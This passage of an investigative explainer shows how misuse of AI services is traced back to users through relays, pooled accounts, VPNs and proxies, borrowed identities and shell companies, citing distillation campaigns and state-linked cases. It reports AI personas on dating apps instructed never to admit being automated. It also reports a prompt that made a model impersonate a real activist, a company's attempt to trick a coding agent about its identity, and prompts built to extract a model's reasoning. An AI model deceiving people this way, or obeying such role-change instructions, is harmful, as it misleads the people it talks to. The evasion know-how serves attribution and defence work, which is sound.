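The first is to obtain accounts cheaply. Besides free trial credits, unused quota and shared subscriptions, Qian lists student and corporate discounts and accounts bought with stolen cards. Sharing a subscription is unlikely to explain the lowest prices by itself. At two cents per dollar of usage, a relay would have to sell $10,000 of usage from a $200 subscription to recover its cost.

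A relay can also cheat buyers by sending their requests to a cheaper model or by charging for more tokens (the small pieces of text that AI companies bill for) than they expected. It can sell their conversations too. Long exchanges with a coding agent are especially valuable because other companies can use them to train models.

When Qian wrote about this in spring 2026, nobody had verified that relays were systematically selling their logs. In September, Anthropic reported that some do. It said that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had trained on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, and that MiniMax had set up a relay behind a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. Anthropic didn't publish the evidence or estimate how common the practice is.

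This trade could help the hospital's investigators, because a copy of the intruder's conversation might survive in someone's training data even if the relay closes and wipes its servers. But a buyer has little use for customers' names, so the copy might show what the intruder asked without any clue to who asked it.

### Sharing an account with strangers

Most people who use relays seem to be ordinary customers. Qian mentions professors, students, hobbyists and technology workers, as well as businesses that use relays for internal work or build them into their own products. Lenhard describes a similar mix, plus some larger buyers who want material for distillation. Neither counted the buyers, and relay operators have no reason to publish customer lists.

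Mixing customers' requests makes each pooled account hard to interpret. If a relay has 1,000 customers who each send 50 requests a day, and it distributes those requests at random over 500 accounts, each account carries about 100 requests a day from about 95 people. Each customer's requests are spread over about 48 accounts.

An investigator who finds the question about the hospital in one of these accounts can't assume that the same person wrote the request before it or the one after. If the previous request includes somebody's name and employer, those details could lead the investigator to an innocent person. The account also contains only a small part of what the intruder asked that day.

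Real relays probably distribute requests less randomly than this. AI companies offer a discount on text that they have recently processed for the same customer, and Qian notes that a relay loses the discount if it keeps switching accounts. A relay can therefore save money by keeping each conversation on one account. Coding and chat software tends to resend the earlier part of a conversation with every new request, so an AI company that still has the text can work out which requests belong together.

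Large companies can end up sharing accounts too. Anthropic says that Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of accounts, and that some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. So strong proof that Alibaba used an account would not show that Alibaba sent every request made through it.

### When the buyer's own record is wrong

A relay can deceive its customers about which model they are using. The hospital intruder's second script might record that GPT-5 wrote every answer, but the script only copies the name the relay supplied.

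Zhang and colleagues tested relays for this between September and December 2025. From the 17 they had identified, they chose three that were popular and offered a good range of models. They tested eight models through each, for 24 combinations. They sent the same questions with the same settings to the relays and the official services, and averaged the results of three runs.

The largest gap was on MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 percent of the questions correctly through the official service and about 37 percent through the relays.

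A second test, called fingerprinting, suggested that the relays had not caused this large fall by substituting a weaker model. In fingerprinting, researchers ask a model a set of carefully chosen questions and compare its answers with those of known models. The fingerprints from all three relays matched Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering, which would save money without changing the model, but they could not confirm this from outside.

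The fingerprints did not match in 11 of the 24 combinations. To check the method, the researchers built six services, three honest and three that secretly used a different model. The method wrongly flagged the honest services 3 percent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce about one false alarm, far fewer than 11. But the check covered only a few models, so the error rate may be higher for others.

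In seven of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was another model from the same developer. In two of these, the relay seemed to be supplying a larger and more expensive model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. That wouldn't save a dishonest relay money, so some of the mismatches may be errors.

The other four matter more to an investigator because in each the closest match was another developer's model. At two relays, the supposed GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. At the third, the supposed GPT-4o-mini resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Anyone can download and run these models, so the relay may have answered the questions on its own computers. OpenAI would then have no record of the questions. If the hospital's investigators ask OpenAI to search for the second script's questions and OpenAI finds nothing, they should consider this explanation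 before deciding that the script never ran.

Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a relay's price and its loss of accuracy, but 24 combinations are too few to rule out a modest one. They tested only three relays and warn against applying the results to the other 14.

SecureWorld reports that in September 2026 the US agencies advised AI companies to secretly weaken their answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. A buyer who gets poor answers through such an account might blame the relay for swapping models when the AI company had lowered the quality.

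### Users who did not know they were using Claude

The hospital's intruder chose to use a relay, but Anthropic's September report describes people who thought they were using a Chinese company's model while that company sent their requests to Claude.

Anthropic says Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same to selected customers who used its models through other companies' coding tools.

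One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to have links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. A DeepSeek customer, an IT operator working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defense ministry, sent requests that exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

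Four logs could contain the surveillance request, and each would give a different impression of it.

| Whose log | What it would show | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | A question to Kimi and an answer under Kimi's name | Only Moonshot handled the data |
| Moonshot's | The customer's account, the question and its transfer to Claude | Nothing obvious, if the log is complete |
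| The relay's | Traffic from Moonshot and the pooled account that carried it | Somebody at Moonshot wrote the question |
| Anthropic's | An account, probably one that appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, asking Claude about cameras in Chengdu | The account holder chose Claude to analyze Chinese surveillance footage |

Anthropic's log accurately records what Claude received. But "the Chinese military used Claude for surveillance" would be a misleading summary, even if Anthropic is right about the user's military links. The user wanted the footage analyzed and had chosen Kimi to do it. Moonshot chose Claude, apparently for its own commercial purposes. An investigator trying to identify the sponsor could therefore name the military for the surveillance and Moonshot for the use of Claude.

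Moonshot's requests would have been hard to notice from the volume on each account. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of about six per account per day, which is no more than an ordinary user sends. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts for nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or up to about 860 per account. A limit of 200 requests a day per account would have caught the average Alibaba account but not the average Moonshot one.

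A few accounts may have been much busier than the average, and Anthropic didn't publish the distribution. Moonshot may also have used the same accounts for other work, since Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to it between May and July.

Xiaomi's campaign shows that timestamps in a log can also mislead. Xiaomi saved customers' conversations with its own models and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi used Claude to answer the customers. Anthropic's log would record when each conversation was replayed, perhaps long after the customer had closed it. An investigator who compared that time with the customer's working hours could wrongly rule out the customer who wrote the messages or suspect someone else.

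These conversations also contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. A name in a request may be a good lead to the person who first wrote the request, but that person may have had no connection to the account.

Anthropic is less certain about what the users knew than some of its language suggests. It says Moonshot forwarded requests "silently", but also that it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. It says DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware. Outsiders also can't check its assessment of the military link.

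Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other companies did not immediately reply to requests for comment on the US agencies' advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesperson rejected the accusations as a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry. The spokesperson made that statement before Anthropic publicly described the forwarding, so it doesn't address the forwarding directly.

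China's internet regulator then began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the possible transfer of user data to Anthropic, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report and questioned staff at the two under investigation. As of September 22, neither had commented publicly and the regulator had not decided on any penalty. The investigation doesn't confirm Anthropic's account, but DeepSeek's and Moonshot's logs could, because they should show which customers' requests went to Claude.

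## Checking whether the named customer is real: VPNs, borrowed identities and shell companies

Some customers open and pay for their own accounts and use them without a relay, but give the AI company a false location, another person's identity or the name of a firm whose owners are hard to find.

Suppose the AI company in the hospital case searches its logs for more questions about the hospital's network and finds some in a third account, which belongs to a small consultancy in Singapore. The consultancy's director passed an identity check with a passport and a live selfie, and every request came through a home broadband connection in Singapore. Investigators still need to find out whether the requests began there, whether the director sent them, and who owns the consultancy.

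### Where the requests began

How useful an IP address is as evidence depends on whose machine it belongs to. A commercial VPN usually runs on servers in data centers, and many customers share each address. An AI company can often recognize such an address and infer that the user is probably somewhere else.

A residential proxy sends traffic through an ordinary household's internet connection. This can mislead investigators more badly, because the address looks like a home. If they ask the internet provider who lives there, they may get the name of a family whose infected television box passed on the traffic. Anthropic says Alibaba used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards for one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. Anyone who looked at those accounts one at a time might have thought they belonged to unrelated people at home.

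Some hacking groups route their traffic through a chain of machines in an operational relay box (ORB) network. An ORB network only carries traffic, whereas the relays that resell AI access also supply accounts. Each machine may have the addresses of only its neighbors in the chain, so investigators have to trace the traffic back one machine at a time.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how APT27, a hacking group linked to China, used Google's Gemini model to speed up work on a program for managing a fleet of devices. Google thinks the program was probably meant for an ORB network. Its code allowed up to three hops (intermediate machines), while a VPN typically uses one. It also supported routers and mobile Wi-Fi units, which suggests the network used mobile SIM cards to get residential IP addresses. These details are good clues to the program's purpose,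 but Google didn't report seeing the finished network in use or explain how APT27 itself connected to Gemini.

Extra hops make a user harder to trace because investigators need usable logs from every machine in the chain, and logs go missing. If investigators had an independent 50 percent chance of getting usable logs from each machine, they could trace a user through a one-hop VPN half the time, but through three hops only one time in eight.

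| Method | What the AI company sees | Who might be able to identify the user | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | A data-center address that many people share | The VPN company, if it keeps logs | Treating everyone at that address as one group |
| Residential proxy | A household's address | The proxy company | Blaming the household |
| ORB network | The last device in the chain, perhaps a home router | Whoever runs the network, or investigators who obtain logs for every hop | Blaming the owner of the last device |

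Investigators can easily read too much into a shared VPN address. Anthropic linked three operations to Chinese police and state security bodies, and found that two of the operations had used the same commercial VPN exit, the server where traffic leaves the VPN for the open internet. If 10,000 other customers used that exit, the match would be weak evidence of a connection. A better reason to group the operations was that all three monitored people whom China's security services regard as threats to stability.

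The consultancy's Singapore address calls for similar caution. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Much of this use could be genuine, because Singapore has many technology workers and regional head offices. But many people in China also use VPNs to appear to be there, so a Singapore address is weaker evidence of location than an address in a country that few VPN users choose.

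Software on the user's own computer can provide evidence that the network address can't, such as the computer's clock and language settings, which a VPN doesn't normally change. *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (AsiaOne, July 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had come under scrutiny for code that could help identify users linked to China. Alibaba responded by classing the tool as high-risk software and banning its staff from using it, according to *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026).

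Anthropic's rules already barred Alibaba from using Claude, so the order suggests that some employees had been using it anyway. But a link to China doesn't prove that a user is there. A Chinese engineer who moved to Singapore might keep a laptop set to Chinese, and a user who knows about the check can change the settings.

### Whether the named person opened the account

An invented identity is fairly easy to recognize because it can't be traced to a real person. In one case in Anthropic's September report, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals signed up through a privacy-focused email provider with an automatically generated username, and connected through a rented server in the United States. The account record contained almost nothing about who the researcher was. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, and those messages revealed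 the research plan and a credible institutional setting.

Invented identities also make it hard to count people, because an investigator may mistake one person's accounts for several people. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh rotating among 29 accounts to produce fake political news. It also found an Iranian malware developer using free accounts spread over 16 "single-operator organizations".

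Other users get an account from somebody else. *Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports that fraudsters are selling fake Claude accounts to Russians, who overpay and may not be able to use the model at all. Izvestia's website receives Russian government funding, so it isn't an independent source on American access restrictions, but the scam would make little sense without Russian demand for accounts.

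A rented account is harder to recognize than a fake one because the owner's name, bank card and face are all real. If the AI company asks for another identity check, the owner can complete it. The company's records correctly identify the owner but don't show that somebody else is using the account.

A real person can also pass an identity check without knowing what it is for. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who later stole an AI vendor's keys, lured victims to imitation verification pages, where they completed a genuine identity check for a real service while the criminal captured their documents and the verified session. Anthropic doesn't report the criminal using this method to open accounts with AI companies. If someone did, the company's records would contain the real passport and live face of a person who didn't know the account existed.

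Qian describes people who are paid to complete identity checks for others. Agents reportedly travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit residents to verify accounts for Chinese users. Qian bases this on informal conversations and desk research, and doesn't say how many people have done it or how much they earn. The account is plausible, but it gives investigators no basis for estimating how many verified accounts have a paid stand-in behind them.

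A similar trade in identities is better documented for Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to give them a digital identity. Qian cites a black market in which iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. This makes it more plausible that people would sell a selfie and a passport scan, but it doesn't show that anyone has used such recruits to get past an AI company's checks.

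The small payment recruits receive may not make up for the risk they take. Qian warns that the people who collect their faces for AI accounts could resell them to open fraudulent bank accounts, invent employment records or make deepfakes, leaving the recruits to deal with the legal and reputational damage. Qian has not traced such cases to particular people. If the images are misused, recruits can't change their faces, and a passport is harder to replace than an email address.

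If the consultancy's director is a recruit, investigators should treat them as a witness before a suspect. A recruit may remember an agent, a payment or the day of the selfie. If a criminal captured someone's identity check, that person may have a deceptive message in their inbox. Someone who rented out an account may have received regular payments. A guilty director could invent any of these stories, so investigators would also need the message or the payment record.

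### Government users with ordinary disguises

Many of the state-linked users in Anthropic's September report hid in the same ways that students and programmers do to get around a country ban, but several of them then told Claude who they were.

| User | How the user hid | Evidence from the account | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Iranian propaganda operations | VPNs and foreign phone numbers | Users named their locations, institutions and roles, and their documents carried official branding | Each operator worked within or for a named state institution |
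| Russian procurement manager | A VPN | The user claimed to work at a Moscow design bureau and wrote tenders for sensitive goods | The goods were probably for Russian government and defense customers |
| Russian drone developers | Rented servers | They built software for an attack drone swarm and said the state had funded them | A small freelance team, not a state body |
| Chinese anti-torpedo designer | A claim to be a manufacturer in the US defense sector | The user wrote a Chinese-language specification meant to win a Chinese manufacturer's approval | Someone associated with a Chinese defense manufacturer, which Anthropic couldn't name |

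In the Iranian cases, the users' own words were far more informative than their phone numbers. Anthropic also used public sources to confirm the roles of people involved, and account data supported the link for one official.

Users' claims about themselves deserve more weight when they gain nothing by making them. An Iranian official who mentions an office while drafting a plan for it has no obvious reason to lie. The anti-torpedo designer had a reason to lie, because a request for help with a weapon might seem more acceptable from an American manufacturer. The drone developers might have exaggerated their government funding to sound important, and Anthropic said it couldn't verify their claims.

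Role instructions can also confuse investigators. Users in several of the Chinese cases told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government, but a novelist or a student could write the same instruction, so it doesn't establish the user's job. In one case, the better evidence was that the user queried a government surveillance database, which most people can't access.

Even when work clearly serves a state, a contractor may be doing it. Anthropic had low confidence that a contractor was behind an operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria, and medium confidence that one was behind a system for monitoring dissidents. Both seemed to serve the Chinese state, but an investigator deciding whom to question could still need to know which company employed the user.

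Accurate customer details can also fail to reveal that a government is involved. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. If the consultant had entered a real name and occupation, the record would still have shown only a self-employed person in that city.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI increasingly lets individual government employees or contractors automate work that once took teams of analysts. This fits the cases in the table, none of which involved a company that a government had secretly set up to buy access. An employee using a VPN may be working for a government that didn't organize the disguise or even know about it.

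Most hidden users at state institutions may also be doing harmless work. In a 30-day search of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If investigators trace the consultancy's account to a Chinese university, they will know where the user works but will need other evidence that the user attacked the hospital.

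Some researchers do have organized help. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where it isn't available. It sent their traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. The platform's developers got their own access through resellers and accounts under made-up identities. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

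That platform was a business with many customers, some of them at military institutions. Anthropic doesn't claim that a government owned it. As with a relay, the platform's records would be an investigator's best way to tell one scientist from another.

### Who owns the company

Even if the director is real and did open the account, investigators still need to know who owns or controls the consultancy. A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately does so. That person may not be the registered shareholder, which may be another company or a nominee who holds the shares on someone else's behalf.

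Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that businesses from restricted countries were still reaching its models through subsidiaries abroad. It therefore barred organizations whose ownership puts them under the control of places where it doesn't offer its products, wherever those organizations operate. The ban includes any entity that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those places.

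Anthropic argued that the law in places like China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their staff abroad would rather not. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted a comment describing Anthropic's ban as the first formal, public one of its kind by a major US AI company.

An indirect owner can control a company even when its calculated stake is below the limit. Suppose a Chinese manufacturer owns 60 percent of a holding company in Malaysia, and the holding company owns 80 percent of the Singapore consultancy. Multiplying the two stakes gives the manufacturer 48 percent of the consultancy, which is below the limit. But the manufacturer controls both companies, because it can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the consultancy's other owners.

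Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count stakes in a chain like this. Because the rule covers control as well as majority ownership, the consultancy would probably be barred despite the 48 percent. An investigator who stopped at the first layer would see only a Malaysian owner, and one who only multiplied the stakes might wrongly clear the consultancy.

This can happen even if the consultancy's customer record is accurate, with the correct company name, a real Singapore address and a valid local bank card. The missing information is in company registers in two other countries, if those registers are public and up to date.

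The 50 percent test also refers to companies, not individuals. If someone in China owned the holding company directly, the test wouldn't clearly apply, although the broader language about control might. A nominee would make the real owner harder to identify, because the register would list the nominee's stake but not the agreement behind it.

Other AI companies don't all set the same limits on who can buy their services. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation in which both companies confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales are legal, even though all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

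The same subsidiary could therefore be an acknowledged customer of OpenAI but barred from Anthropic. Its name in OpenAI's records would not be a sign of deception. If it signed up with Anthropic under an unrelated company's name, that would be evidence that it wanted to avoid the ownership rule, but not that it planned to break into anything.

Chinese companies have reportedly found several ways around Anthropic's rule. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) names the financial technology company Ant Group and TikTok's creator, ByteDance, among firms said to have used overseas entities, cloud services or VPNs. now財經's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude*, citing the Financial Times, says that Ant used cloud providers and overseas affiliates. An overseas affiliate isn't necessarily a shell company, since it may have an office and employees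 and openly use its parent's name.

Five ByteDance employees told the Financial Times that the company didn't help them get access to Claude, but that this year it began reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions. If an engineer signed up under their real name, Anthropic's records would identify the right user and the card that paid, but only ByteDance's expense records would show that the company had covered the cost. Investigators would then have to ask whether the engineer was working on a company project or just using a staff benefit.

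### The thinner evidence for fronts

The clearest allegation of a hidden corporate owner is that MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company. Anthropic says the shell company has no obvious links to MiniMax and doesn't disclose who owns it. The relay sells access only to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training.

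The list of models is better evidence that the relay collects conversations with rival models than that MiniMax owns it. If MiniMax does own the relay, it is odd that the relay doesn't sell MiniMax's products. Collecting those conversations would explain the omission, but so would a wish to keep the ownership secret.

The list is much weaker evidence that MiniMax owns the relay. An independent relay might also sell only American models, because customers in China can buy Chinese ones directly. Suppose 60 percent of independent relays sell only American models, and a relay that MiniMax owned would certainly do so. If investigators started with odds of 1 to 20 that MiniMax owned this relay, the list would raise those odds only to 1 to 12.

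Anthropic presumably has other evidence of ownership, but it hasn't published any. Shared directors, payments from MiniMax, or logins by MiniMax employees to run the service would all be more persuasive than the list of models. MiniMax doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the allegation.

Anthropic also describes a "fleet of throwaway organizations" behind a network of more than 20 dating apps, which it tracks as GTG-15001. A China-based app studio advertised the apps as fully human, but Claude played most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages.

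The studio mixed in about one real worker for every three AI personas. The workers made video calls and followed users on social media so that the apps would seem genuine. Another company's model suggested replies for the workers to send.

"Organizations" here probably means customer accounts, not registered companies. Anthropic uses the term for the unit a customer sets up on its platform, and the Iranian malware developer had 16 of them using only free accounts. Creating one takes far less effort than registering a company. The GTG-15001 case includes no registration numbers or directors' names, so it is better evidence of disposable accounts than of shell companies.

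Most of the studio's accounts came through Chinese relay networks, so the names on them probably belonged to the relays' suppliers. Some accounts belonged to the studio's own employees, and those were likely more useful to investigators. The personas followed the same instructions, including an order never to admit that they were automated. An AI company that still had the text of these instructions could use it to link accounts that had nothing else in common.

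A front can also be meant to deceive people other than the AI company. Anthropic found that a user it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates had created a fake human rights group by copying a real Swiss organization's identity. The group published reports that the state had written. It was meant to mislead the reports' readers, and Anthropic doesn't say that the group held the Claude account. If the hospital's investigators found a similar fake group in the consultancy's files, they would have evidence of deception, but not necessarily of who had paid for the AI.

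Many real consultancies have no website and only one employee, so investigators shouldn't decide that the consultancy is a front on those grounds alone. They would learn more by checking who pays its AI bill, who else has logged in to manage the account, and whether its director runs a dozen other companies from the same address.

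## Tracing the user behind the account

The hospital's investigators now know that questions about its network came from three accounts, which belong to the freight firm, the design studio and the Singapore consultancy. They can't tell from those names who wrote the questions. But people who switch accounts usually keep the same habits, employer and goals, so investigators can look for patterns the accounts share.

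It makes sense to start with the records the AI company already has, because outsiders take longer to answer and need to know what to search for.

### Grouping accounts that behave alike

An AI company can group accounts that share a payment method, work at the same times or send prompts with the same structure. Anthropic found shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical traffic patterns among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026. It suspected load balancing, in which software divides a job among several accounts to finish it faster and attract less attention. Unrelated customers would have no reason to share work this way.

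Shared wording can also link accounts, as with the instructions for the dating-app personas. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts together send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

A template can also connect different kinds of work. Anthropic describes a user in Kenya who had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50, made to look like spontaneous public comments. The same user promoted retail brands under a marketing persona, using an identical template. This suggests the user was a commercial marketer, but Anthropic never learned the person's real name or who was behind the campaign.

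Accounts may also match because their users have the same supplier or software. A merchant who opens accounts in bulk may pay for all of them with one card. Two unconnected attackers in Anthropic's September report used public programs such as PentAGI, which organizes AI agents for security tests and attacks. Similar prompts in two accounts could come from such a program.

Prompts may show what a group of accounts is for without showing who runs them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the user's language. The range of questions suggested that someone wanted to copy Gemini's abilities in languages other than English. Google didn't say who was responsible, and it says such attempts come from companies and researchers around the world.

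Users can make their accounts harder to group by paying with different cards and rewording their prompts. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, and Anthropic says this made the campaign harder to recognize as a single operation. A user could also imitate someone else's prompt template to mislead investigators, but would need to see it first.

Suppose the questions in all three hospital accounts come after the same 40-word instruction, including the same spelling mistake, and investigators can't find that instruction in any public program. One person probably wrote it, but several colleagues might be using it, so the requests belong together but may come from a team.

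### Why a shared pool doesn't identify a user

Several customers may be behind one group of accounts, as Anthropic found when it investigated Alibaba. On June 10, 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used roughly 25,000 fake accounts to run about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5 (ChinaTechNews, *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic*, 2026). In September, Anthropic reported more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, the largest such campaign it had measured.

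Either the campaign grew very quickly after June 5, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the last eight weeks covered by the July count. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before then. The campaign could have grown that much, since it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, but Anthropic didn't explain the difference between the two counts.

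Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning (the steps a model works through before it answers) between text tags. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models.

When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Such a move can link the two pools, because if one kind of request disappears from a pool on the day of a ban and soon appears in another, the same customer probably sent both.

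But some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The fixed instruction could help separate Alibaba's requests from the rest, if nobody else used it. Anthropic doesn't say how it divided the traffic, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 151 million exchanges might belong to another customer.

Volume can help investigators decide which accounts to examine first. The averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of accounts and days.

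| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | About 26 |
| Zhipu, 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to about 860 |

An account with 860 exchanges a day sends a request every 100 seconds, day and night. That stands out if the account supposedly belongs to one person using the chat website. By contrast, the customer requests Moonshot forwarded averaged only about six per account. A volume of 860 a day would be less remarkable for a business with automated software, such as the freight firm, which sends 2,000 requests a day to fill in customs forms.

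Alibaba's two averages differ so much partly because the lower one assumes that every account was active for all 45 days. The 25,000 accounts averaged 1,152 exchanges each. An account running at the peak rate would have sent that many in less than a day and a half. If Anthropic banned accounts soon after they became busy, the long-term average would make them look much less active than they were. Investigators should therefore average only over the days an account was active.

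The Zhipu figures cover one part of the company's campaign and are based on the assumption that both numbers refer to the same ten days. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, rotated among the accounts while sending Claude's captured reasoning back to Claude for cleaning, so it could train its GLM models on the text.

### Matching network addresses and metadata

Request metadata is the information that arrives with a prompt, such as the sender's IP address, the time and the software version. Some of it, like the software version, is easy to fake because the user's own program supplies it. An IP address is harder to fake because the AI company sends its answer there, and the user needs access to a machine at that address to receive it.

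A single mistake can help investigators trace the user. If the consultancy's user forgot to turn on a VPN and connected from a manufacturer's office, investigators could infer that the user probably had access to the manufacturer's network. They would still need to rule out a visitor on the guest Wi-Fi or an intruder who had taken over one of the manufacturer's computers.

Even experienced attackers make security mistakes. Anthropic says one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates exposed the address of a server used to prepare attacks, along with several tokens that controlled Telegram bots. Google Threat Intelligence Group also says it used state-backed hackers' security failures to disrupt their campaigns, but it doesn't describe the failures.

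The February attributions relied heavily on metadata. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, and Anthropic says it traced the accounts behind them to specific researchers at the company. Some of the prompts asked for versions of politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship. Many Chinese AI developers might want those, so the metadata is much better evidence that the user was DeepSeek.

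Tracing an account to a researcher doesn't by itself show that the employer approved of the activity, because the researcher might be working on a private project. That is less likely when coordinated traffic from many accounts is collecting material for training a model.

Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot because the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. How convincing this is depends on which details matched, and Anthropic doesn't say. Anyone can copy a name or job title from a public profile into a program's settings, but it would be much harder to send requests from a staff member's usual network.

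Even an accurate network match may lead only to the account's supplier. In one case, Anthropic traced an account's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. One customer used it to write an entire grant application, in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application was a better guide to that scientist's identity than the logins, which were evidence about the relay.

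Investigators can also be more certain that the same actor runs two groups of accounts than they are of who that actor is. Anthropic used shared infrastructure to link two groups of accounts that were used to monitor Chinese dissidents. It had high confidence that the same actor ran both groups, but only medium confidence that this actor was a government contractor.

### What users reveal in their prompts

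People often tell a model things they wouldn't put on a sign-up form. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group, GTG-10007, as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had been an intern at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic doesn't say how it learned this, but students do ask models for help with coursework and job interviews.

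Many people fit any one of these details, but very few would fit all three of the university, the internship and the interview. The details don't implicate either company in the group's attacks on roughly 50 organizations, since a student could be taking part without an employer's knowledge.

A grant application can be even more revealing because it usually lists who will do the work and where. Anthropic blocked a request for help with an application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein told The New York Times that the company still didn't know whether anyone intended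 to turn the research into a weapon.

The most prominent person in an account's prompts may have nothing to do with the account. In one influence operation, a user had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and chat with his contacts in Iran. The user told Claude, in Persian, that it was now the activist. An investigator who skimmed those conversations might mistake the activist, a victim of the operation, for the user.

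Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, even though the accounts had no infrastructure in common. The users repeatedly mentioned the MEK's leaders and used the phrase "per our contract". In most of their material, they also changed the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" to the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". At least four of the people involved worked for official media outlets of the MEK's political wing. Anthropic thinks the operation was likely directed centrally but couldn't verify how much control the leadership had.

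The text of a prompt can mislead investigators about who wrote it, because users lie and wording is easy to copy. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that APT31, a hacking group based in China, claimed in prompts to Gemini to be a security researcher trying out a testing tool. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. An instruction telling Claude Code this is an obvious lead to MiniMax, but a competitor could write the same words.

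Investigators should give more weight to material that an impostor couldn't easily obtain, such as a company's unpublished code. The customer conversations that Xiaomi replayed to Claude are another example, since few organizations would have had them. But many had passed through outside routing services, which could have kept copies, and some intermediaries sell their logs. Investigators would need to rule out those services as the source before treating the conversations as proof that Xiaomi sent them.

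### Comparing requests with events elsewhere

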